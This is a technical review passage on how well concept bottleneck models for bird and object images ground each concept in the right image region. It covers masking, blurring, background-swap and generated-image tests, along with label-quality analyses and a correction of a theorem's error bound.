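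Suppose three invented predictors all give "white tail" 0.95 for an untouched photograph, and an experimenter then covers one part at a time:

| Predictor | Score with tail covered | With belly covered | With head covered | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tail | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| Uses the belly | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.285 |
| Hardly responds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

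Averaging over irrelevant masks can obscure a strong dependence on one wrong part. If the bird had ten other parts instead of two, and the belly-based predictor lost 0.02 under each of the eight extra masks, its irrelevant masking would fall from 0.285 to 0.073.

CUB marks only the centre of each part, so Raman and colleagues mask the pixels that are within 0.3 image widths of the part's keypoint and closer to it than to any other keypoint. A full disc of that radius would fill 28% of a square image. The second condition shrinks the mask most where keypoints are crowded, so a mask over the crown may be small while one over the tail spreads into the background. For COCO, which provides a box around each object, they mask the box.

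### Changes in score on birds and everyday objects

The table shows their results for the three models with annotated concepts. All figures are mean changes in the predicted score.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
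| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

On CUB, masking the concept's own part has almost the same effect as masking another part. The results for individual parts are similar. Covering the belly changes the scores for back concepts by 0.10 on average, and it affects belly concepts no more than back or forehead concepts.

The contrast is clearer on COCO, at least for the CBM. This may be because everyday objects occur more independently of one another than the parts of a bird do, or because a box hides an object more completely than a trimmed disc hides a wing.

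Raman and colleagues describe the CBM's result on CUB as "only a 4.7% difference" between the two masks. This is a relative difference; the scores themselves differ by 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. They also write that covering a concept completely causes at most a "15% loss in accuracy", but the formulas don't use labels, so they can't measure accuracy. For example, a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.80 has changed by 0.15, but the prediction is still "present". Saralajew and colleagues make the same mistake when they say that masking changes the concept accuracy of CEMs and ProbCBMs by at most 3.5 points.

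Raman and colleagues list an accuracy for each model, between 67% and 68% for these three on CUB, without saying whether it is for species or concepts. It is almost certainly for species, because a predictor that always answered "absent" would score higher on the 112 concepts, at about 80%. The same column also gives 74.6% for a label-free CBM, whose concepts have no annotations to score them against. The masking results therefore don't show how accurate these predictors were on the concepts.

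Hiding the named part also changed the label-free model's predictions about as much as hiding another part did (0.053 and 0.052). In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out boxes around the relevant parts for models of this kind. Saralajew and colleagues report that the models' scores kept 87–90% of their value.

### How large a response to expect

A change of 0.113 is larger than it sounds, because even a perfect predictor would score far below 1 on CUB. About four in five labels for the 112 concepts are "absent". If a bird has a dark tail, a perfect detector of "white tail" outputs "absent" before the tail is covered and probably still does afterwards.

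If a detector gives 1 for a visible white tail and 0 for a dark or hidden one, hiding the tail changes only the "present" scores. With a base rate of 0.2, the average absolute change over all concepts is about 0.20. If the detector instead gives a hidden part the base rate, each "present" score falls by 0.8 and each "absent" score rises by 0.2, so the average absolute change is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

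The CBM's response to relevant masks is 0.113, about half the lower of these two figures. Its response to irrelevant masks is 0.107, when it should have been close to 0. The CEM and the ProbCBM hardly respond even to relevant masks, with changes of 0.035 and 0.008.

COCO scores need to be judged by a different standard, because an absent object has no box to cover. If the average includes only objects that are present, a perfect detector should score close to 1, so even the CBM's 0.144 is a weak response.

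### Synthetic shapes and the advice to prefer CEMs

Raman and colleagues also tried both masks on their synthetic shapes, where they could compare the results with locality leakage, the largest change their search could produce from outside the part. All three models were 100% accurate.

| Model | Locality leakage | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
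| CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

The CBM has the worst possible leakage, yet it responds clearly more when the mask hides the named shape than when it hides the other one. The CEM leaks less but responds almost as much when the mask hides the wrong shape. The CBM's two results are compatible because some pattern of pixels on the right can overturn its answer about the left, but a plain mask there usually doesn't.

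The CBM's 0.500 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose squares and triangles are equally common, the predictor is always right and fully confident, and the mask removes every trace of the shape. Call the score after masking b. The change is 1 − b if the concept was present and b if it was absent. The shapes are independent, so nothing left in the image shows which case applies, and the average change is

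½(1 − b) + ½b = ½

for any value of b. The result therefore follows from accuracy and confidence, and it would be the same for a predictor that paid attention to the whole image. The CEM's lower figure may only mean that its scores were less extreme to begin with. Scores of 0.88 for "present" and 0.12 for "absent", for example, would give 0.38 as long as b lies between them.

So the irrelevant mask is the informative one here, and it counts heavily against the CEM (0.355 against 0.052).

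Raman and colleagues nevertheless recommend models with more representational capacity, "e.g., CEMs or ProbCBMs", where possible. The lower leakage in these two models supports this, though they were compared with a seven-layer CBM. In an earlier version of the paper, Raman and colleagues found that both leaked about as much as a four-layer CBM, so a shallower CBM might do just as well.

The masking results mostly go against the advice. On CUB, both newer models respond less to irrelevant masks, but they respond just as little to relevant ones. The CEM's small gap on COCO could be due to chance, because the two figures vary between runs by 0.009 and 0.012. The ProbCBM's results on COCO support the advice best. Its scores change three times as much under the relevant mask as under the irrelevant one, compared with one and a half times for the CBM, but its absolute gap is only a third as large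 as the CBM's. This evidence gives little reason to choose a CEM for its locality.

### Blurring the part instead of blacking it out

Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test in their October 2026 audit, with two useful changes. They tested only concepts labelled as present, so the many "absent" labels could not dilute the average. They also used two kinds of control, a mask at a random place and a mask over an unrelated part. They blurred each masked area and recorded how far the concept's score fell. They averaged the results over groups of concepts that share a part, which stops parts with many concepts from dominating.

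The paper compares a CEM with its own patch-limited model, both trained on class-level labels. The figures below for unrelated and random masks come from subtracting the contrasts reported in the paper.

| Blurred area | Fall in CEM score (scale 0 to 1) | Fall in patch-limited score (scale −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Unrelated part | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| Random place | 0.017 | 0.082 |

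The CEM agreed with about 95% of the class-level concept labels, yet blurring the part named by a concept lowered its score for that concept by only 0.034. A random mask produced half of this fall. Blurring any part of the bird produced most of the other half, which leaves 0.003 specific to the named part.

The same blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who checked the concept scores for the reason would see almost the same numbers as before. This can happen because a CEM passes a vector for each concept to the label predictor, and the vectors can change while the scores stay nearly constant. A simple classifier that Saralajew and colleagues fitted to the CEM's concept scores alone reached 69.7% species accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself, so the vectors carry information that the scores lack.

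The 19.4% applies only to blurring the named part. Without the corresponding figure for random masks, it's hard to say how many species predictions changed because the named part was hidden and how many changed because some of the photograph was blurry.

The patch-limited model responded much more strongly. Its score fell by an average of 0.437, which is 0.355 more than under a random mask. The score fell by 0.755 with masks over the head but by only 0.135 with masks over other parts. The smaller fall fits the model's tendency to use the head in place of other parts. A more direct test of this tendency would blur the head and record only the scores for bellies, wings and tails.

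Saralajew and colleagues report that the patch-limited model's class prediction changed in 29.1% of cases overall, 49.4% under head masks and 13.9% under the other masks. These figures are hard to interpret because they are described in the table as changes in the model's own prediction, but the model's class layer was never trained and performs at chance level. They would mean more if they came from the separate classifier that the audit uses elsewhere to measure this model's species accuracy.

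The drops for the two models also cannot be compared directly. They are on different scales, and the CEM used a different network and was given photographs that were not cropped around the bird. The tests covered 25,994 image-concept pairs for the CEM and 69,228 for the other model. Saralajew and colleagues advise comparing masks only within each model.

### The mask as new evidence

An ideal mask would remove the evidence and add nothing. A black disc over a white tail hides the white feathers but also adds something that looks a bit like black ones, so a perfect detector of "black tail" might give a higher score once the tail is covered. Raman and colleagues' formulas count this as a response to the relevant mask, even though the score rises because the disc looks like a black tail.

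Raman and colleagues tested whether the masks' colour matters by filling them with the average pixel values of the training images instead of black. The results for each part looked much the same, and the concept's own part still didn't stand out. So the black fill is unlikely to be the main reason for this, although both fills are flat patches with sharp edges, which the networks hadn't seen in training.

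Blurring avoids the sharp edges but has a worse problem, because many of CUB's concepts are colours and a mild blur leaves a white belly white. A perfect detector of "white belly" could reasonably give the same score after such a blur. Some of the weak responses in the 2026 audit may therefore be correct, depending on how strongly the blur mixes the part with its surroundings. Repeating the test with a grey or average-coloured fill would help to settle this, as would reporting results separately for colours and for patterns such as "striped breast".

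Any mask can also disturb the network's features as a whole. In a standard CBM, a concept's raw score is

‖w‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the overall size of the list of features for the photograph, ‖w‖ is the size of the concept's weights, and cos θ measures how well the two lists align. (In this formula, g is the feature list that the concept scores are computed from.) Saralajew and colleagues found that photographs with larger feature lists had more concepts with extreme scores, with a correlation of 0.575. If a mask made the whole list 10% smaller without changing its direction, every raw score would shrink by 10%, whichever part was underneath. This could account for some of the similarity between relevant and irrelevant masks on CUB, though the masking experiments don't test it.

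The same difficulty arises when researchers hide everything except the bird. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* does this on CUB and two other datasets, and concept accuracy falls even for the least affected model, by 5.45% on CUB. The drop may come partly from reliance on background and partly from showing the network a bird with no surroundings.

An alternative to painting over pixels is to build a network that can leave parts of the image out of its calculations. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) does this with a concept bottleneck that processes medical images as patches. The design guarantees that neither the concept scores nor the diagnosis can depend on the patches hidden by a given mask. The network doesn't have to process a black shape, but the guarantee doesn't make the mask a good one. The masks ranked evidence no better than ordinary explanation methods did. They beat a simple guess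 that the important area is in the centre, but only when the crop no longer centred the nodule.

### How much of the part a mask has to hide

A mask that is too small leaves some of the evidence visible. This is a risk on CUB, where the nearest-part rule may leave the far end of a long tail uncovered.

Raman and colleagues tested this with tail colour and tail shape. They dropped the nearest-part rule and increased the mask radius from 1% to 30% of the image width. They looked only at predictions with at least 75% confidence and expected the confidence to move towards 50% once the tail was hidden. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even large masks did not change confident predictions much.

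This makes incomplete covering a less likely explanation. In many photographs, the largest disc would hide much of the bird as well as the tail, so the remaining confidence must come from what is still visible or from a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the image.

However, the expectation of 50% is too strict for some predictions. Any given tail colour occurs in few species, so a good predictor should still give "white tail" a low probability when the tail is hidden. A confident "absent" prediction that stays confident after masking is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, but a "present" prediction that stays confident is much more suspicious.

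### Why a still score is not a local score

The ProbCBM on CUB, with changes of 0.008 and 0.007, passes half of the test almost perfectly because covering other parts hardly affects its scores. A constant predictor would do even better on that half, so a small response to irrelevant masks is evidence of locality only when the response to relevant masks is large.

The sigmoid function that converts raw scores to probabilities can also make responses small. It is nearly flat at both ends, so a large change in the raw score there has little effect on the probability. If covering the tail lowers the raw score from 6 to 3, the probability falls by only 0.045, from 0.998 to 0.953. If it lowers the raw score from 1 to −2, also a loss of 3 points, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12. The CEM's average fall of 0.034 could therefore reflect a considerable loss of evidence. Researchers could check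 whether it does by recording the raw scores, but a user who sees only the probabilities would still be misled.

Class-level labels are another reason the predictors' scores change little when the named part is hidden. These labels reward a high "white tail" score even when a branch hides the tail, so a predictor trained on them still scores the concept highly when a disc covers the tail. Hidden parts affect user studies too. For an experiment with two similar sparrows, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) kept only photographs in which every relevant body region was visible, because participants could not otherwise have checked the concept predictions.

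If a predictor can use the tail, the belly or the head, covering only one of them may have little effect because the other two are enough. Covering two or three together would reveal this. The experimenter can also do the reverse and hide everything except the tail. A predictor that can use the tail should still give a high score for a white tail and a low one for a dark tail, while one that recognises the species from the head would have lost its evidence. Hiding so much of the image makes the artefacts worse, but comparing white and dark tails under the same kind of mask would cancel out some of the artefacts' effect.

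## Changing the background or one attribute of the bird

Masking a white tail hides its colour, so the picture no longer shows whether "white tail" is true. Repainting the tail black instead makes "white tail" false and "black tail" true. A good edit also still looks like a photograph of a bird, without the flat or blurred patches that make masking results hard to interpret.

Researchers have tested concept predictors for birds with two kinds of image edit. Changing the background should not affect the concept scores, while changing one attribute of the bird should affect only the scores for that attribute.

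### New scenery behind the same bird

Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of bird photographs to make a dataset they call TravelingBirds. They used the whole-bird outlines that come with CUB to cut each bird out of its photograph, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In the training set, they gave each species its own randomly chosen type of scene, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. For the test set, they shuffled the assignments, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

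They trained new models on these images. The table sets their errors beside those of the models trained and tested on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, changed scenes | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
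| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The background lies outside every part of the bird, so a strictly local predictor would ignore it. These predictors got roughly eight concepts wrong per photograph, compared with roughly four for the ordinary ones.

A predictor that used only the background would give the cuckoo the concept list of whichever species was shown in coffee shops during training. About one label in five is "present", so two unrelated lists would disagree on at most about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of concepts. The observed error was only 7%, which suggests that the predictors mostly used the bird.

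Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Each of the 112 concepts is present in at least ten species, so in training it appeared against at least ten types of scene, and no single type predicts it well. The network without concepts could rely on the background more easily, because each type of scene appeared with only one species.

A modest concept error can still lead to a large species error. In the independent model, the new scenes could affect the species prediction only through the concept scores, yet its species error was twice that of the ordinary model.

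Some of the extra error may come from the pasting rather than the change of scene. A cut-out sparrow in a kitchen has odd edges and the wrong lighting, which the ordinary models had not encountered. Testing the cuckoos on new forest paths would have separated the two effects, but the results table covers only the shuffled scenes.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how much an ordinary CBM depends on backgrounds. Real backgrounds give some hints about the species, such as water behind a duck, but not enough to identify all 200. Koh and colleagues made the background predict the species perfectly in training and then broke that link, so their results show what predictors learn when the background is an unusually reliable cue. They call this a "toy experiment" and don't expect bottleneck models to be more robust with every set of concepts or every kind of change.

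Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, compared the same test birds on their original backgrounds and on those of TravelingBirds. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that a CEM computes for each concept, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity varied a lot, so the background affects what the CEM passes to its label predictor. But because the comparison covers only the vectors, it doesn't show how often the prediction for "white throat" changed from present to absent.

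Changing the background doesn't test whether a predictor uses one body part to predict the concepts of another, because the head, belly and tail all move to the coffee shop together. A predictor that recognises the cuckoo from its head and infers the other parts' concepts from the species would give the same concept scores there as on the forest path, so it would appear perfectly local.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

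Detecting that predictor requires images that break up the usual combination of parts. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), short for "Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011", provides 38,400 generated images of birds that each have one attribute their species lacks.

They used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image matching a text prompt remains. Asking it for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, since the crown of a blue jay is blue in nearly every picture the model has learned from. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images at once, one from the prompt for the blue jay and one from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. They call the method Tied Diffusion Guidance:

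1. Start both images from the same noise.
2. At each step, let the model predict the noise to remove from each image.
3. Wherever the two predictions are close, replace both with their average. Elsewhere, keep each image's own prediction.
4. Remove the noise and repeat, averaging a smaller share of the values each time, until the images develop independently.
5. Keep the blue jay and discard the other bird.

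Let t run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. The share of values that get averaged is 1 while t is above t_max, 0 once it is below t_min, and in between

η(t) = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))^k

For colours and shapes, Bader and colleagues set t_min to 0.2, t_max to 0.9 and k to 10. The share is then 100% down to t = 0.9, about 21% at t = 0.8 and 0.1% at t = 0.55, so the two images have little in common beyond the early steps, when the rough layout forms. Because patterns are harder to transfer, Bader and colleagues keep the share at 100% down to t = 0.6 for them and name a particular guide species, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

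The result is a new picture rather than a retouched photograph, so there is no matching picture with the same pose, the same branch and a blue crown to compare it with. The test can therefore check whether the score is right, but not how much it changed.

### How the images were checked

Bader and colleagues first generated 20 ordinary images of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in all 20 images. They then ran a visual question-answering model on the real CUB photographs and kept the 45 attributes it identified with at least 90% accuracy.

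That gave 1,485 pairs of a species and a new attribute, with 500 images for each. Images in which the question-answering model didn't find the new attribute were discarded, and only the 50 it was most confident about were kept for each pair. Pairs with fewer than 50 such images were removed, which left 831 pairs.

Four volunteers checked 40 random images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that the volunteers found clearly present in fewer than 90% of the images, along with pairs in which too much else about the bird had changed. The final set has 768 pairs and 32 attributes, only 17 of which are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn. The volunteers judged 98.9% of the images for those 17 to be correct.

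### How often the predictors noticed

The table shows how often each predictor detected the new attribute and how often it still predicted the one that had been replaced. (For the second figure, the paper reports the share of cases in which the model correctly left out the old attribute.) A perfect detector would score 100 and 0, while one that recognises the species and predicts its usual attributes would score close to 0 and 100.

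| Predictor | Training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute still predicted | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| CBM, independent | instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
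| CBM, joint | instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Human volunteers | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The two standard CBMs in the first rows match about 97% of the labels on CUB, but on SUB they predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. In one example, a CBM predicted exactly the same concepts for a blue jay with a yellow crown as for a normal blue jay. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer concepts from the predicted class.

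Calling these models pure species lookups slightly overstates the average results. A pure lookup would hardly ever detect the new attribute, but these models detected it in more than a third of cases. They seem to use the altered part some of the time, or at least something else that changed with it.

Bader and colleagues also stress that every model did worse than "random chance", which they set at 50%, the score of a coin toss. But a predictor that ignored the image and answered "present" as often as attributes are labeled present would detect only about 20% of the new attributes. Comparing the two middle columns is more informative. The CEM stands out in that comparison because it predicted the new attribute over three times as often as the old one. However, its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, barely better than always answering "absent".

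The model with one network per concept was meant to be less prone to shortcuts because its concepts share no weights. Its results almost exactly match those of a predictor that always outputs "absent", so they don't show whether separate networks reduce shortcuts. Four more CBMs were trained on the annotators' degree of certainty instead of yes-or-no labels. They detected 6–13% of the new attributes and still predicted 6–8% of the old ones, which also looks like a general tendency to predict "absent".

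Instance-level labels made the independent CBM less likely to keep predicting the old attribute (26.4% against 48.4%), but it also detected fewer of the new ones.

### Are generated birds just unfamiliar?

The main reason to doubt these results is that the networks were trained only on real photographs. Generated images may differ from photographs in feather texture, sharpness or lighting in ways that people overlook but that affect the networks' predictions. If so, the CBMs might also get the concepts wrong on a generated blue jay with a normal blue crown.

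Bader and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would be the most useful control. They report two weaker controls. The volunteers chose the right attribute 94% of the time, so the attribute is visible, but people cope with unfamiliar images far better than networks trained on a few thousand photographs do. The bird classifier recognised all the ordinary generated images of the 33 species, so at least one network trained on CUB can handle pictures from this generator. But that classifier isn't one of the tested CBMs and predicts species, not concepts, and Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species because it succeeded on them.

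They also tested CLIP and similar models, which learn to match pictures with text from very large collections and so have seen much more varied images. These models had to pick one attribute from each group or "none", so chance is about 9%. They picked the new attribute in 39–47% of cases and the old one in 18–27%. Broader training therefore doesn't solve the problem, although these models are also only 79–80% accurate on real CUB photographs.

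Unfamiliarity alone also doesn't easily explain which mistakes the standard CBMs made. If it were the only cause, the CBMs should predict the old attribute about as often as they predict attributes in general, or about 20% of the time. They predicted it in nearly half the cases, which suggests that they still recognised the species and gave it its usual attributes. This argument is rough, because some of the replaced attributes are probably more common than average.

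The rest of the bird also doesn't always stay the same. When volunteers judged whether each image still showed the intended species, 27 of the 33 species passed more than half the time, but only 10 passed more than 90% of the time. Western grebes, Pacific loons and green violetears changed the most. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because the new attribute is still present and the variety is useful.

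This matters more for a locality test. If a cardinal with a spotted breast looks partly like the brown thrasher that guided it, a predictor could get "spotted breast" right from the thrasher-like head. It could also stop predicting the cardinal's usual attributes because the bird no longer looks like a cardinal. A correct answer on SUB is therefore weaker evidence than a wrong one. A wrong answer shows that the crown didn't determine the "yellow crown" score, but not what did.

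### Later edits, and birds built from parts

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) edited bird images by inserting a layer of 15 concepts into an image generator trained on CUB, switching a few randomly chosen concepts to their opposites and generating the image again. They then ran an ordinary classifier and a post-hoc CBM on both versions. The CBM changed its species prediction more often than the ordinary classifier did, but the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when they switched five concepts.

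Unlike SUB's edits, theirs come in pairs, so they could in principle show whether switching "black wing" changes the "black wing" score and leaves the others alone. Instead, they measured how much the whole list of concept scores changed. They also confirmed the switches by reading the generator's concept layer, but a switch there doesn't guarantee a visible change in the picture.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, describes an automatic test for image edits. One model outlines the region that the edit should affect, and the test accepts the edit only if colours and structure changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. Applied to a repainted tail, this test would rule out most of the drift that affects SUB.

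Drawn birds avoid drift altogether. The FunnyBirds program assembles cartoon-like birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses it to swap one part and leave the others unchanged. The networks it tests were trained on the same kind of image, so the edited birds resemble the training images. The paper studies directions that represent concepts inside ordinary classifiers, not CBMs. Bader and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher that tested CBMs on comparable drawings and found that they struggled when concepts were highly correlated. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers synthetic datasets for CBMs that let researchers choose the concepts and decide how reliable the annotations are.

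But an experimenter can't use drawn birds to test a predictor that has already learned from CUB, so the edit has to start from a real photograph. The experimenter could record all 112 scores for a photo of a white-tailed bird, then repaint the tail black in one copy and the original white in another, and score both copies. Any change in the white copy's scores would come from the editing itself, and subtracting it from the change in the black copy's scores would leave the effect of the colour.

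## Why accurate predictors use evidence from elsewhere

A concept predictor learns to use any evidence that helps it reproduce its training labels. It may be able to label a bird's tail from the head alone, because the usual labels are the same for every photograph of a species and because features of different body parts tend to occur together. Experiments with playing cards and simple shapes help separate these two causes.

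### Looking up the species' list

A network that looks up a concept list for the species it recognises would match every class-level label if it always got the species right, and can still match most of them if it sometimes gets the species wrong. The CEM in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues named the right species for 76.9% of photographs and matched 94.9% of the concept labels. A lookup with the same species accuracy would use the wrong list for 23.1% of photographs. Two unrelated lists differ on about 32% of concepts, so even if it confused species at random, its concept accuracy would be about 92.6%. If it mostly confused similar species, whose lists differ on only 22% of concepts, it would reach 94.9%. A lookup could therefore produce the CEM's score, though this doesn't prove that the CEM is one.

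The CEM's answers also resemble species lists. Saralajew and colleagues rounded its scores to yes or no and searched the 200 lists for the closest match. On average, the closest list differed from the CEM's answers on only 3.9 of the 112 concepts. A human worker's answers for a photograph differ from the list for the bird's own species on about 20. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the list closest to the CEM's answers may belong to another species. A perfect detector's answers would also be close to the species list for a typical bird in full view, but they should differ more when a part is hidden or the bird is unusual.

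### Why workers disagree with the species' list

The workers' answers match the class-level labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the mismatches to hidden parts, workers' mistakes and the majority vote, which erases differences within a species. For example, if workers mark a buff belly in 24 of 60 photographs of a species, all 60 get the label "absent", which contradicts the workers' answers for those 24.

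Keeping only the answers that workers rated "definitely" raises agreement to just 84% and discards about 45% of the pairs, so unsure workers are not the main problem.

Workers contradict about 30% of the "present" labels from the species' lists but only about 15% of the "absent" ones. Out of 100 labels, roughly 20 are "present" and 80 are "absent", and workers disagree with about 6 of the "present" labels and 12 of the "absent" ones. The worker saw a concept that the species' list lacks in about 65% of the disagreements because "absent" labels are so much more common. When a network is trained on the label that a tail is white, there is a considerable chance that the worker who looked at that photograph did not mark it as white. To reproduce such a label, the network often has to use something other than the tail.

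An honest detector could score above 82%, although Saralajew and colleagues describe that figure as a bound in one of their appendices. In the same appendix, CBMs and CEMs trained on instance-level labels matched the class-level labels on 84.1% of pairs, more than the workers did. A likely reason is that a network trained on thousands of answers averages out some of the individual mistakes, much as the majority vote does. The 84.1% doesn't show how far above 82% an honest detector could score, because these networks may also use species cues.

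It would probably still fall well short of 95%, because there would still be hidden parts and unusual birds. A predictor that always answered "absent" would get roughly 79% on class-level labels, which also makes all of these figures less impressive.

The AUC shows more clearly how much easier class-level labels are to predict, because guessing scores 50% however rare a concept is. The ordinary CBM reached 89% when trained and tested on class-level labels and 64% when trained and tested on instance-level ones. Some of that gap comes from noise in the workers' labels, which no network could predict. But class-level labels are also easier because the species determines every one of them, so a network can predict them by recognizing the species, without seeing the parts any better.

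### Predicting one concept from the others

Labelling each photograph separately removes the perfect lookup, but a network may still be able to infer the belly's label from the breast. Raman and colleagues state a theorem about how accurate such a predictor can be.

Suppose that some concepts are already known without error and that we want to predict another one, the target. We have s rules, such as "if the breast is white, the belly is white". Whenever a rule's condition holds, the rule is right with probability at least 1 − α. Each condition holds in at least a fraction β of images. According to the theorem, some predictor that uses only the known concepts then satisfies

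error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The proof builds this predictor explicitly:

1. Check the condition of the first rule. If it holds, give that rule's answer and stop.
2. Otherwise, go on to the next rule and do the same.
3. If no condition holds, answer "absent".

For example, take "white belly" as the target and three rules, based on a white breast, a white throat and a white undertail. Each of these is present in 60% of photographs, and when it is present, the belly is white 95% of the time. Then α is 0.05, β is 0.6 and s is 3, so the bound is

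0.05 + 0.4³ = 0.05 + 0.064 = 0.114

The predictor should therefore be right at least 88.6% of the time without using any pixels from the belly. With six such rules, the bound on its error rate falls to about 0.054. The α term covers mistakes by a rule that applies, and the (1 − β)^s term is meant to cover photographs in which no rule applies.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof gets (1 − β)^s by multiplying the chances that each condition fails, which is valid only if the known concepts vary independently. This assumption is awkward for a theorem about correlated concepts, because concepts that all correlate with a white belly usually correlate with one another too.

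The bound fails in a small example. Two known concepts always appear together, in 80% of images. The target is present whenever they are, and otherwise has a 50% chance of being present. Each concept gives a rule that is never wrong, so α is 0, β is 0.8 and s is 2. By the theorem, the error should be at most 0.2² = 0.04. But the second concept adds no information to the first, and in the 20% of images where both are absent, any predictor that uses only these concepts is wrong half the time. The lowest possible error is therefore 0.1.

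Requiring independence would not repair the theorem. Suppose the two known concepts are independent and each is present with probability 0.8. The target is always present if both are, and otherwise it is present with probability 0.5. When a given concept is present, the target is present with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so α is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14. At least one concept is missing in 36% of images, and a predictor can only guess in those, so the best possible error is 0.18, which is above the bound. The proof fails because the predictor uses the second rule only when the first concept is absent, and in those images the second rule is right half the time instead of 90% of the time.

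With a single rule, the bound becomes α + (1 − β), and it holds without any assumption of independence. For several rules, a weaker bound always holds:

error ≤ sα + (the probability that no rule applies)

Each rule is wrong on at most a fraction α of all images, so s rules add at most sα to the error rate. The final "absent" can be wrong only on images where no rule applies.

The result also holds in the case that matters most for birds, where the breast predicts the belly in both directions. Suppose a white breast usually means a white belly, any other breast usually means the belly isn't white, and each rule is wrong at most a fraction α of the time. Exactly one rule applies to each photograph, so predicting the belly from the breast has an error of at most α. If each rule is right 95% of the time, the breast alone predicts the belly with 95% accuracy. With class-level labels, all photographs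 of a species share the same labels, so the species predicts every concept with α equal to 0.

The theorem's formula is wrong in general, but its main conclusion holds. If concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can accurately predict one using evidence of another. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether training produces it.

### Playing cards with perfect labels

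In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) avoided label errors by generating pictures of three playing cards on varied backgrounds. Each concept is a card, such as the four of clubs, and the class is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. A concept's label is "present" exactly when its card is in the picture.

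The playing-card dataset has three versions with 10,000 pictures each. In the first, cards are dealt at random from the full pack. The second also uses all 52 cards but makes every hand rank equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others. The third uses only 11 cards in six fixed hands, one for each hand rank, which makes it the counterpart of class-level labels for birds.

To see which card each concept score came from, they made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card named in the concept.

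| Version | Concept accuracy | Share of relevance on the named card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | mostly 70–80% |
| Poker hands | 99.91% | mostly 70–80% |
| Six fixed hands | 99.99% | low for most cards |

The version with the highest accuracy has the worst relevance maps. For comparison, a network trained without concept labels put 30–40% of the relevance on the named card, and an even spread over the three cards would put 33% there.

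The makeup of the six hands explains most of the failures. The two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always next to each other and to the three of hearts, so a network could use the four to predict the two without making an error on any training picture. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appear in two hands that have no other card in common. The simplest evidence for each of these cards is therefore the card itself, and both maps peaked in the right place.

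A high share can mislead in this version. The five of clubs scored well, but the network also used that card to predict the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts. If the network uses the same card to predict every concept, that card's own concept will look well grounded.

This experiment also helps address the concern that layer-wise relevance propagation may produce much the same saliency map for every concept. When the hands varied, the same method on the same type of network produced clearly different maps for different cards. The poor maps for the fixed hands are therefore unlikely to be caused by the method.

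Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations are both critical. The cards provide good evidence for the importance of varied combinations, but little for that of accurate labels, because the labels are perfect in all three versions. Testing the effect of label accuracy would require deliberately making some labels wrong in the random hands.

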